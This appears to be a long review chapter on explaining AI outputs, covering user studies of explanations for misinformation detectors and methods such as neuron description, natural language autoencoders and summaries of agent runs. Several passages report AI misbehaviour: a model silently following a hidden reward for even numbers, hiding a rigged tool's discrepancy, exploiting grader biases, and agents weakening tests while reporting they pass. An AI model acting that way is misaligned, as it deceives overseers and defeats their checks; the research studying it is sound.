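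A rough calculation suggests that these scores require little understanding of the assistant. Among the stories shared by people without an assistant, 68.4% were true. Suppose an ordinary participant judges stories with that accuracy and always expects the assistant to agree with them. Their prediction is correct when both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's, that happens in 0.684 × 0.75 + 0.316 × 0.25 of cases, or about 59%. Someone who only projected their own beliefs onto the assistant would therefore score between the two groups. The 68.4% is only a stand-in for accuracy, because participants could skip stories they were unsure of, but the calculation shows that a score of 62% is weak evidence of insight into the assistant.

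The two studies are consistent. In both, people given more explanation understood the system better than people given less. Mohseni and colleagues also compared explanations with no explanation at all, and found no detectable advantage. Their fullest version differed from the heatmaps in kind as well as amount, because it covered articles and sources. It may have done better because it covered the right things, rather than because it showed more.

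### Distrust or confusion

People who saw the heatmaps agreed with the assistant at a rate of 0.51, compared with about 0.70 in the other groups. Mohseni and colleagues interpret this as healthy distrust. In their view, people found out that the assistant was reacting to keywords, thought this was a poor way to detect fake news, and relied on the assistant less.

Some of the evidence supports them. When asked how the assistant reasoned, 63.5% of the heatmap group mentioned keywords, compared with 17.9% of the group shown no explanations. The heatmap group also gave the lowest estimate of the assistant's accuracy, at 45.55%. The estimates were 58.70% in the group shown article and source scores and 53.05% in the group shown no explanations.

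The assistant was right 75% of the time for every group. All the groups underestimated its accuracy, and the heatmap group did so by the most, 29 points. That group was also the worst at predicting what the assistant would do, which suggests that its members' distrust didn't come from understanding the system. One participant who had felt sure of understanding the assistant reported matching perhaps one of the four predictions. The heatmaps also covered only two of the four detectors, so anyone who concluded that the assistant looked only at keywords was wrong about the other two.

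Another possibility is that people in this group stopped consulting the assistant. The agreement rate is the number of stories a participant inspected and agreed on, divided by the number they shared or reported, so a person who rarely opens the prediction gets a low score whatever they think of it. The heatmap group did click on the assistant less than the group with all the explanations. By the same arithmetic as before, someone who ignored the assistant completely would still reach the same verdict about 59% of the time, so a rate of 0.51 is hard to explain by distrust alone.

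Distrust is well judged if people reject the wrong outputs and keep accepting the right ones. The published agreement rates don't separate right outputs from wrong ones, and the team left the heatmap group out of its comparison of how truthful the shared stories were. Most plausibly, people learned one true thing about the assistant, thought less of it and consulted it less, but didn't learn which outputs it would give. Anyone repeating the experiment could find out whether the distrust was well judged by reporting agreement separately for right and wrong predictions.

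### The same scores drawn differently

The heatmap itself may have been part of the problem. An attention weight shows how much a network draws on a word, but not whether the word pushes towards "true" or "false". In the invented detector, "Doctors" at −0.4 would get the same shade as a word at +0.4, so the reader would have to guess which way each one pushed the prediction.

*XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?* (Lim and Perrault, 2023) happened to isolate this difference. The researchers showed 180 people 12 political headlines, half of them true, each with a verdict from an automated fact-checker. One group of 30 saw only the verdict. Three groups also saw word scores in the style of LIME, SHAP or attention, three common sources of feature attributions, and the last two saw social media comments or excerpts from other news articles. The displays were mock-ups, and the three word-based ones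 used the same underlying scores. The LIME and SHAP versions used colour to show which way each word pushed the verdict, while the attention version used a single shade.

Participants rated each headline on a four-point scale from "false" to "true", and the researchers converted the ratings into a score for agreement with the fact-checker. The SHAP group averaged 3.49, significantly higher than the 3.24 of the group without explanations. None of the other displays raised agreement significantly, including attention, whose group averaged 3.21. So whether a display shows plus or minus signs may matter more than how many words it highlights.

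Participants also agreed more with one another when they saw LIME or SHAP explanations. The standard deviation of their scores was 0.39 with LIME and 0.44 with SHAP, compared with 0.57 without explanations. Lim and Perrault see this as a sign that people were relying on the explanations. That reliance is good if the fact-checker is right, but the experiment scored participants as if its verdict were always correct. It therefore can't show whether explanations would also lead people to agree with a wrong verdict.

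None of the displays changed how willing people were to share the stories. But Schmitt and colleagues cite a study by Epstein and colleagues in which explanations made warnings about fake news more effective at influencing what people share, so the question is open. Thirty people per group is also a small sample for detecting a modest effect.

Of 133 usable comments on the displays, 52% were positive and 27% negative. Some people called a display "simple" while others called the same one "cluttered". Trust was the biggest problem, with 23 people calling the fact-checker untrustworthy and 7 calling it trustworthy. Some of these objections were to automated fact checking itself, which more detail about word scores would not address.

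### Replacing scores with sentences

A sentence can carry direction, context and outside facts in a form everybody can read. Schmitt and colleagues tested this with 406 online workers and 27 journalists, who rated the truthfulness of eight news items with help from a simulated AI system. One group saw only the system's rating. A second group also saw a label for how hard the article was to read and highlighted passages, with one colour for claims worth checking and another for emotional language. The third group got a short written explanation instead. The system was wrong about two of the eight items.

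With the system's help, the online workers' accuracy rose from 73% to 82%, which was better than the 75% the system achieved alone. The journalists' accuracy rose only from 88% to 89%. Schmitt and colleagues report that the written explanations helped the online workers most and brought them close to the journalists' level.

That last comparison is weak because each version had only eight to ten journalists, and the gap between them and the online workers was not statistically significant in the version without explanations either. Also, people rather than software composed the written explanations, partly from material on fact-checking sites, to imitate what an ideal system might produce. These explanations could include facts that the article lacked, so readers may have benefited from those facts rather than from any insight into the system.

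The same explanations raised trust, and online workers followed the system's two wrong ratings more than the journalists did. More detail doesn't protect against this if the detail consists of reasons to believe the verdict. Schmitt and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Nguyen and colleagues, in which wrong predictions often made people less accurate, but those who could interact with the prediction often recovered. Letting users change something and see how the verdict changes may help them more than another paragraph of justification.

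Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transparency*, later appear to reanalyse the same experiment, since the recruitment figures and several test statistics are identical. Their paper therefore shouldn't count as a replication. They add that accuracy varied more from person to person with written explanations than without, among both journalists and online workers. An average improvement can therefore hide the fact that the explanations misled some people.

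In the 2025 paper, participants also described how they normally judge an article, and about 69% of their answers mentioned the source's reputation. When asked what else they would like to see, they most often named the source, followed by details such as the publication date and references for the article's claims. A minority in each version asked how the system had arrived at its rating: 20.3% without explanations, 10.0% with highlights and 8.3% with written explanations.

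### When a second explanation disagrees with the first

*Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that showing users one explanation of a claim's wording and another of its source can help a great deal or not at all. GPT-4o wrote two short explanations for each claim. The "content" explanation covered the language, such as an emotional tone, and the "social" explanation covered the speaker's job, party and record of accuracy. Each was an argument that the claim was true or that it was false, and on some claims the two conflicted. Participants never saw the system's final verdict.

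In the first study, 213 people judged eight claims about COVID-19 and rated how useful the explanations were from 1 to 7:

| | No explanation | Content only | Social only | Both, in agreement | Both, in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 57.67% | 73.06% | 70.64% | 85.06% | 60.56% |
| Rated usefulness | – | 4.39 | 4.55 | 5.74 | 4.84 |

Adding a second explanation raised users' accuracy by at least 12 points when the two explanations agreed and lowered it by at least 10 when they conflicted. Yet users rated the conflicting pair as more useful than either explanation alone. A designer who tested the display only by asking users for their opinion would have kept a version that did not improve their accuracy.

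The second study, with 231 people, showed the explanations one after the other. After a conflicting second explanation, accuracy was between 22% and 35%, while people without explanations scored 48% on claims about COVID-19 and 56% on political ones. This gap is large, but the comparison is only descriptive because Gong and colleagues left the group without explanations out of their statistical tests. They also calculated a score that gives credit for justified confidence. For COVID-19 claims, this score differed by 51 points between agreeing and conflicting second explanations when the social explanation came first, but by only 8 points when the content explanation came first. They suggest that people judge quickly from facts about a speaker and easily change their minds when they see more information, whereas an analysis of the wording makes them think harder from the start. The order had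 no such effect for political claims.

Agreement between explanations is not a sign that they are correct, even though these results seem to favour explanations that agree. Across the full set of claims from which the team drew its material, GPT-4o's verdicts were right on only 43.67% of the claims where its two explanations agreed, and on 87.22% of those where they conflicted. People who saw agreeing explanations in the experiment were right 85% of the time, so most of the explanations selected must have supported the correct verdict. In a tool that showed every agreeing pair, the same persuasive effect could have made users less accurate.

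This also counts against one remedy that Gong and colleagues consider, which is to have the software rewrite one explanation until it fits the other. They acknowledge that this would make the system appear more confident than it should. Users can learn from a conflict between two lines of reasoning that the case is difficult, so removing the conflict makes the display shorter and smoother but hides its most useful information. The team also suggests warning people about the conflict before they read either side. This keeps the information, but they have not yet tested whether the warning improves judgements.

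### Letting people see the evidence

An explanation of how a model reached its verdict helps people predict what the model will do, while evidence, such as the document that a claim misquotes, helps them judge the claim. Someone with good evidence can catch the model's error without understanding the model. The professional fact-checkers in *Show Me the Work* (2025) wanted both explanations and evidence.

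*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) examined how people without that training divide their attention between the two. Its 208 participants each saw eight claims from fact-checking sites, with a verdict and a certainty score from a mid-sized language model. One group also read an explanation of the verdict. A second group read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, which pointed out passages where the sources agreed or clashed. A third group saw only the verdict and score restated in words. All participants could click to open the two documents the model had based its verdict on. They then chose whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research.

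People named the evidence as the most useful source of information, regardless of whether the model was right, whether it was certain, or whether they had an explanation. They opened the evidence less often when they had an explanation, but returned to it when the explanation looked weak. People who trusted the system more relied more on its explanations and less on the evidence.

An explanation saves readers effort by standing in for the evidence, which works well unless the explanation is convincing but wrong. That case needs separate treatment when comparing people's decisions. Trusting readers most need to check the evidence, but they are the least inclined to do so. Participants also judged usefulness themselves, and the 2025 work on conflicting explanations found that such judgements are an unreliable guide to accuracy.

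The set-up worked against evidence in some ways and favoured it in others. In a trial run, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true. Several became so absorbed in the documents that they ignored the AI, so the team changed the question and set a limit of five minutes per claim. Evidence still ranked first after these changes. But the documents were short, relevant and one click away on the same page. In an earlier question-answering study that the team cites, the evidence was behind links to other websites, and participants opened one or more of the links only 22–28% of the time.

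### Choosing a level and noticing when it is wrong

A common compromise is to show a short explanation first and offer more on request. One participant in the 2023 study asked for a small label with a link to the reasons, and Lim and Perrault recommend this approach, particularly for phones. If a full explanation takes 30 seconds to read, a moderator with 200 headlines a day would spend 100 minutes reading every explanation, but only 15 minutes if they opened 30.

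The saving depends on users opening the right 30. People tend to ask for reasons when an output surprises them, and an error that matches their own mistake won't surprise them, as with the doctors and the chest X-rays. Many people don't ask at all. Mohseni and colleagues mention a survey in which a large majority of news readers wanted explanations for their recommendations, followed by a live test in which readers didn't open them. A team that uses this design can check its logs to see whether users open the details more often when the output later turns out to be wrong. If they don't, they are in effect getting only the short version, and the software should open the details automatically in some cases, such as when the model is uncertain.

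Showing everything at once can also confuse users. In a pilot for *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024), the software displayed each hint together with its explanation, which was so prominent that users read it before the hint and were confused. After small changes to the layout, they read the hint first. The same team added a box that asked people to reconsider if they closed the explanation in under 27 seconds, the median time that the more attentive users of an earlier version had spent on it. Reading times are easy to collect, and if most people close an explanation within a second or two, it is too long, badly timed or of no use to them.

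Whether to show evidence or reasons depends on what the user has to do. A moderator who judges one story at a time needs evidence on the same page, with its source named. When Warren and colleagues removed source names, participants still tried to guess how reliable the sources were. Someone deciding whether to adopt the tool, or which stories to send to it, has to predict its behaviour over many cases, and the documents behind a single verdict are little help with that. Reasons do harm when users who receive them stop opening the evidence and accept more false verdicts. Evidence defeats the tool's purpose when people do the whole check themselves and the verdict no longer saves them any work.

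The experiments support adding another form of explanation only if it covers something the others miss, as the article and source scores did beside the heatmaps. A rise in users' satisfaction without a rise in correct judgements is a warning sign. With a single form, the warning sign is that users agree with the model less, and by as much when it is right as when it is wrong. This means the explanation has made people less willing to rely on the tool without showing them where it fails.

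The right amount of detail also depends on the user's experience. The 2024 survey of experiments cites Szymanski and colleagues, who found that novices gain less from explanations than experts do and are more likely to feel satisfied without good reason. It also cites Nourani and colleagues, whose work suggests that people form a more accurate mental model if they see an overview of the system before the details of single cases. A newcomer with five minutes may therefore benefit more from a page about what the detector reads and where it fails than from ten heatmaps.

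Some readers should also get less detail because it could help them evade the fact-checker. Two participants in the 2023 study pointed out that anyone who knows which words a fact-checker penalises can write around them. Whoever wrote the spice headline, for example, would only have to delete "miracle". Lim and Perrault therefore suggest showing word scores only to the people who build and supervise the system, and giving the public examples or written explanations, which reveal less about how to evade it.

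## Having a language model write the explanation

People wrote the explanations that helped readers most in the fact-checking experiment by Schmitt and colleagues, but they couldn't write one for every output of a busy system. A language model can, because it writes a paragraph in seconds. What that paragraph can reveal about an AI model depends on the information the language model was given. This might be the scores or chart from another explanation method, a question and the language model's own answer, measurements from inside a network, or the log of a long piece of work by an AI agent. The prose is equally fluent in all four cases, so readers can't tell from the wording what evidence it is based on.

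### Putting scores and charts into words

Suppose software gives a language model the word scores from the invented headline detector and prompts it for a two-sentence explanation. A good one would be "The label is 'false' mainly because of 'miracle' and 'stunned'. 'Doctors' and 'diabetes' counted slightly the other way." All of this is in the table of scores. The language model might add that such words are common in health scams, but that reason is in neither the table nor the detector. Some systems add reasons like this on purpose. *What do you base that conclusion on?* (Berman, 2026) describes software that uses outside knowledge to explain why a loan's length affects a credit decision. Its explanation is that lenders prefer short loans because borrowers are more likely to repay them. That may be true of lenders, but it doesn't come from the model that made the decision.

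Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested how people respond to machine-written text beside a chart. They took seven charts from published work, including a SHAP chart of one patient's risk of death and a heatmap over a photograph of a circuit board. They gave each chart as an image to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, with notes on the task, the data, and the model being explained and its performance. They prompted it to write six parts: the AI's purpose, the chart type, how to read the chart, what it shows in this instance, an example or analogy, and the practical implication.

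The 128 online participants saw all seven charts twice, with and without the text, in random order. After each chart, they rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood how the model works and how much they trusted its prediction. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points, to 3.96, and perceived trust by 0.26 points, to 4.01. Perceived understanding rose for every chart, by between 0.19 points (highlighted words in a biography) and 0.53 points (the circuit board). People who seldom used explanation tools gained the most. Gains were nearly the same among the 75 participants who passed all the attention and honesty checks. An earlier group of 63 people, who read texts by GPT-4o, showed a similar pattern.

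These ratings measure how well people felt they understood, not whether they could predict what the model would do. The experiment also didn't separate predictions that deserved trust from those that didn't. Almost all of the rise in trust went together with the rise in perceived understanding. Truss and colleagues suggest this could be because people understood the charts better, or because a logical-sounding text gave them an illusion of understanding.

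Another reason for caution is that the language model was instructed to end with how the AI helps real users, including improvements in accuracy if available. The text for the circuit board therefore ended by saying that heatmaps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on faulty and faultless boards) from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study. These figures may be correct, but they are not in the heatmap, and they could make readers trust the prediction more without helping them understand it. Giving the same figures to people who saw only the chart would have separated the effect of the figures from that of the rest of the text.

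This procedure needs only one request per chart and no access to the model being explained. Readers can check the text against the chart, but those who most need the text are the least able to do this. Errors can also arise both in how the chart represents the model and in how the text describes the chart.

### Taking the words directly from the model's terms

Even a true explanation can mislead if it leaves out the rule behind a decision. Berman imagines a bank that adds up the digits of an applicant's annual income and grants the loan if the sum is even. Someone who earns €31,000 gets the loan, because 3 + 1 = 4. The bank can truthfully tell every applicant that it based its decision on income, but those it turns down will wrongly conclude that they were rejected for earning too little.

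Berman's method produces sentences for which the rule that readers supply is bound to be right. It works for generalised linear models, which add up weighted features and convert the total into a prediction:

prediction = g⁻¹(β₀ + Σ βᵢRᵢ + Σ βᵢ(Xᵢ − Rᵢ))

Xᵢ is the patient's value for feature i, Rᵢ is the value for a reference patient, βᵢ is the feature's weight, β₀ is a starting value, and g⁻¹ converts the total into a prediction that rises as the total rises. The software puts the terms of the last sum into words. Suppose a model predicts whether a patient will be satisfied with back surgery, and back pain, on a scale from 0 to 10, has an invented weight of −0.1. If the patient's pain level is 4 and the reference is the average of 6, the contribution is −0.1 × (4 − 6) = +0.2, and the software lists "relatively mild back pain" as a positive factor. If the reference is instead an ideal candidate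 with a pain level of 1, the prediction stays the same, but the contribution is −0.3 and the software lists "relatively severe back pain" as a negative factor.

Someone who sees mild back pain among the positive factors will infer that the model predicts better results for milder pain. This inference must be correct, because the patient's value is below the reference, which makes Xᵢ − Rᵢ negative, and the contribution can only be positive if the weight is negative too. With a negative weight, less pain always raises the prediction. LIME or SHAP scores for a neural network don't guarantee this, because the effect of pain might reverse at other levels or in combination with other features.

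Berman added these explanations to a prototype of a decision tool for Swedish spine clinics and showed it to four orthopaedic surgeons, one of whom was a research collaborator. One surgeon's own explanation for an imaginary patient agreed with the model's reasoning. A participant asked whether satisfaction changes with age in a straight line, as the model assumes. The data did show a slight curve, peaking at around 35 years. The wording had made the assumption clear enough for an expert to question it, but four people are too few to show how often doctors would do so.

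The software needs no language model, but somebody has to write the phrases for every feature, and the model being explained has to be of this simple kind. The wording is also coarse. The software can call a value relatively low or high, but not "very high", because readers might think the feature mattered a lot, and how much it mattered also depends on its weight.

### A model's account of its own answer

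A self-explanation needs no chart or second model, and the model can write it before or after the answer. If the model reasons in words first, this text, known as a chain of thought, becomes part of the input it uses to compute the answer. The reasoning can therefore affect the answer, although it may leave out other influences. If the user asks for reasons afterwards, the explanation can't have contributed to the answer. The model writes whatever its training makes likely after that question, that answer and a request for reasons. Ordinary training doesn't compare this explanation with the computation that produced the answer.

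In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out another drawback of asking afterwards. A model that is given the whole conversation can draw conclusions it hadn't drawn when it answered. For instance, if a researcher asks whether an exchange was a safety test, the model may combine clues that played no part in its earlier behaviour. The method also depends on the model reporting honestly.

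A typical error is to leave out something that shaped the answer, and the missing influence can be decisive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, asked its model Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100. They put a line of code that rewarded even numbers in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. Without this line, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even one, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. Small changes to the prompt altered this effect, and it didn't appear in Anthropic's public service. In another test, Claude used a rigged tool that returned 492 for a calculation when the correct answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, so a reader would assume that the tool had confirmed the result.

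Such cases are consistent with earlier experiments in which chains of thought did not reliably describe a model's behaviour. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) cites these experiments.

Developers can also use reference answers to train a model to explain itself. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) takes these answers from existing methods that examine a network from outside. For example, to find out what makes a particular internal pattern appear, researchers run the network on many inputs and record which ones produce it. They then train a model to give the same explanation when asked. The trained models also did well on patterns that were not in their training data. *Activation Oracles* (2025) cites evidence that models explain their own computations better than a different model does, which suggests that they can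 draw on information that is hard to get from outside. But the models also learn any mistakes in the reference answers.

An explanation after the fact requires one more reply, while a chain of thought makes every answer longer and slower. Readers can check the facts, the arithmetic and whether the conclusion follows, but not whether something has been left out. For example, a user who couldn't see the line of code about even numbers would have no reason to suspect that it existed.

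### Explaining, simulating and scoring a neuron

Instead of asking a model about itself, researchers can give a language model measurements from inside a network. A neuron is a small unit of the network that computes one number, its activation, for every token of a text. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model, in three steps:

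1. **Explain.** GPT-4 receives passages of text with the neuron's activation for each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 receives only this description and new text, and predicts the activation for each token as a whole number from 0 to 10.
3. **Score.** Software calculates the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

To make the two comparable, as *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes, the software sets negative activations to zero, stretches the others to the same 0–10 scale and rounds them. Here is a made-up neuron with three candidate descriptions:

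| | Doctors | stunned | as | miracle | spice | cures | diabetes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 8 | |
| Predicted from "medical words" | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 9 | 0.95 |
| Predicted from "names of diseases" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0.63 |
| Predicted from "sensational words" | 0 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 0 | −0.35 |

For "medical words", the predicted and actual activations both average 3. Multiplying each token's two deviations from that average and adding the results gives 81. The squared deviations add up to 74 for the actual activations and 98 for the predictions, so the score is 81/√(74 × 98) ≈ 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. "Names of diseases" misses two of the three words that strongly activate the neuron but still scores 0.63, because it gets the strongest one right. A description that is much too narrow can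 therefore still get a middling score.

Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement of the same title that most of the descriptions scored poorly, that people wrote better ones than GPT-4, and that the procedure took a lot of computing power. Even a high score shows only a correlation. A neuron that responds to full stops might signal that a capital letter comes next or help to count sentences, and the description "responds to full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

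A description can also sound more exact than it is. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) checked whether each neuron responded to all texts that referred to the concept in its description and to no others. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates.

One reason may be that a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers have therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal state into a few "features" from a large dictionary that the autoencoder learns in training. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) extended automatic description to millions of these features. In a newer scoring test called fuzzing, a language model receives a description and some passages with certain tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description.

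Software can often pass this test without the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored tests of 500 features of the small model GPT-2. Passages in which the feature was inactive had 3.6 marks on average, compared with 1.9 where it was active. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in the inactive passages, achieved a balanced accuracy of 96.9%. Language models that had the descriptions achieved 83.8%. Chen found no sign that the language models were counting marks, and existing rankings of descriptions may still be correct. But a high score on these tests is weak evidence that a description is good.

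A better check is to swap descriptions between features. When Chen used ordinary stretches of text without such giveaways, one scoring model's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.33 when it had the right description and at 0.01 when it had another feature's. Chen recommends publishing every score with the best result of a rule that ignores the description. Comparing scores from different set-ups is also risky, because *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that choices in the testing procedure account for most of the variation between scores.

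A newer system, described in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), creates difficult test cases for a draft description and revises the draft in response to criticism from a language model. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a method that needs no example passages after training. The software inserts a feature into the internal state of a specially trained language model, which then completes the sentence "The target concept is:".

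### Putting activations into words

The same idea works for a network's whole internal state at one token, a list of often thousands of activations. This can show what a model has registered about a particular conversation, whereas a description of a neuron covers its behaviour in general. *Activation Oracles* trains a language model to answer questions about such a list, for which researchers need examples with known answers. The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026, doesn't need them. It consists of two language models:

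1. The verbaliser receives the activations h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of a few hundred tokens.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activations. Its attempt is ĥ.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that make the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² small, and adjusts the reconstructor to make it smaller still.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

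FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average of all the activations. Always guessing this average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

This objective does not require readable English. When the team began with plain copies of the target model, the verbaliser produced nonsense. They therefore first trained both parts on another Claude model's summaries of what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. To check whether the descriptions contained a private code, the team paraphrased them, translated them into French and shuffled their points. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words carried most of the information.

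Such descriptions helped a team investigate why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply, and before any obvious clue in the message. This led the team to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. In another test, the team had the model complete a rhyme about a carrot. The description mentioned "rabbit" before the model had begun the second line. The team replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the description, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's state. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

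The descriptions also contain made-up details. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned. False statements about the text were common and did not become rarer with training. Statements about the text's general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Readers can check all of these against the text, but they have no such check for statements about what the model was computing. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the example of a description about dogs when the text is a recipe. The description is probably wrong, but nobody can rule out that the network was representing dogs.

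Even an accurate description may not explain much. It has to distinguish one set of activations from others so that the reconstructor can rebuild that set, but it can leave out what the network does with those activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this objection.

Another objection is that the verbaliser may only be inferring the input text, which the user already has. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this with twelve models that had learned to conceal a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). The verbaliser had never been trained on these altered copies, yet it named the secret word at 14% to 27% of the tokens. Copies of the same original model received identical text but produced different secret words, so the information must have come from the activations.

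In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers gave the open model Qwen3-8B either a document or descriptions of its own activations at four to eight points in that document, then asked about hidden attributes such as the writer's native language. The model was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 ways of asking. Its activations evidently contained information that it did not report when asked directly about the document. Part of the advantage could come from the verbaliser, since the model that writes the descriptions is a full language model and may add its own inferences.

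For someone investigating a faulty model, the most relevant comparison is with other tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate why a model behaved oddly. The model had learned to exploit the supposed biases of the system that graded it in training. The agent could find the cause without access to the training data when it used an autoencoder that writes descriptions, but sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. When the agent could search only the part of the training data containing the documents that pointed to the cause, an ordinary search did well and the descriptions added nothing.

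Cost limits how widely people can use the method. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, the main training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. Training a new verbaliser for every altered copy of a model would often cost more than the investigation itself. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that an existing verbaliser can be used on lightly altered copies. Reconstruction was noticeably worse only for the largest model they tried. Another way to save money is to train one verbaliser for several models, as in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026).

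### Summarising what an agent did

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, to carry out a task in many steps. The person in charge often needs to know what the agent did over an hour or more, rather than why it produced one output. In the research tasks in the *Atlas* (2026) user study, a run lasted 84 minutes on average and involved about 170 documents and other artefacts. The Atlas software turns each step into a card that describes what the agent did and why, what it learned, and which options it pursued, postponed or ruled out.

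The "why" on such a card is the least certain part. If it comes from the agent's own notes, it is a self-explanation and may leave out what led to the step. If the summarising model infers it from the actions, the model may have made it up. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) avoids the problem by instructing the summarising model to describe only visible actions and edits, and not to guess at unrecorded reasoning or whether the work was correct. This makes the summary easier to check against the log, but users have to work out the reasons themselves.

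When there are thousands of runs, people need to find patterns across them. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used GPT-5 to examine 2,184 transcripts for signs that agents had ignored instructions, failed to check their work or exploited flaws in a test. The researchers started with simple questions and refined them, usually into a written decision tree, so the model had explicit criteria for flagging each behaviour. They could then compare agents' success rates in runs with and without a given flag.

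Having a language model read every step becomes too expensive when a company's agents take millions of them. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a cheaper method. Software converts each step into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then groups steps with similar numbers. A language model reads a small sample from each group and names the group. Users can see how common each kind of step is, search the full text for error messages, and open any step.

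The accuracy of a group's name depends on the sample the language model reads. Suppose the model reads 20 steps from a large group and calls it "tidying up temporary files", but 5% of the steps delete files that the user wanted to keep. The chance that the sample includes none of these is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Rare but serious actions are the most likely to be hidden by a harmless name. Dar also warns that long blocks of code can distort the grouping, and that old groups may no longer fit if the agents' behaviour changes.

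Links from the summary to the log make errors easier to find. *Transect* (2026) puts activity labels, recorded events and token use on a timeline that links reviewers to the original transcript. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether organising the evidence also helps a language model decide what to tell the user. Their software uses fixed rules to sort the record into requests, actions and responses, group related ones and keep a reference to the source of each. Because the rules are fixed, this stage can't add anything that isn't in the record.

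Sun and colleagues then asked eight language models to pick out decisions that the user should check. In one part of the test, they cut off 100 real programming sessions just before the user objected to a decision, and asked the models to find that decision and the evidence for it. Seven of the eight models scored higher on all three measures with the organised record than with the raw one. But none scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any measure, so a user who relied on these reports would still miss many of the decisions that mattered. In another part, they changed how programs behaved in ways that the existing automatic tests didn't detect, for example by replacing exact matching of answers with approximate matching. An agent could make such a change and truthfully report that all tests had passed.

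Better reports don't necessarily help people find errors more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking the work of an agent that operated a computer. When people were given a long list of steps and summaries, they missed small errors that had large consequences. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

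## Checking that an explanation is true of the model

An explanation can be well argued and correct about the world but false of the model it describes. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered "yes" and explained that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. Anyone who believed this explanation would expect GPT-4 to also answer "yes" when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, but it answered "no".

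Readers can't spot the mismatch, because they see only the explanation and not the computation behind the answer. Chen and colleagues collected four explanations for each question, had people rate how plausible each one was, and checked how well it predicted the model's answers to related questions. The two measures were almost uncorrelated (0.012). Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.388, so careless rating can't account for the result. Training a language model on human approval may therefore make its explanations more convincing without making them more accurate.

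Many researchers rely on such explanations anyway. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that involved chains of thought. In 21.7% of them, the method or a safety argument depended on the chain being a true account of the model's reasoning. The share was 40% among the 35 medical papers.

To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers have to experiment on the model. They change the input, the explanation or the model's weights, and check whether the result is what they would expect if the explanation were true.

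### Removing the features said to matter

If an explanation names the features that produced an output, removing those features should change the output more than removing others. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, credit groups led by Samek and Montavon with proposing to test saliency maps by altering the input. In a deletion test, software removes the feature with the highest score, runs the model again, and repeats this with the next feature.

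The invented headline detector gave "Doctors stunned as miracle spice cures diabetes" a 79% probability of being false. This is how the probability changes when words disappear in two different orders:

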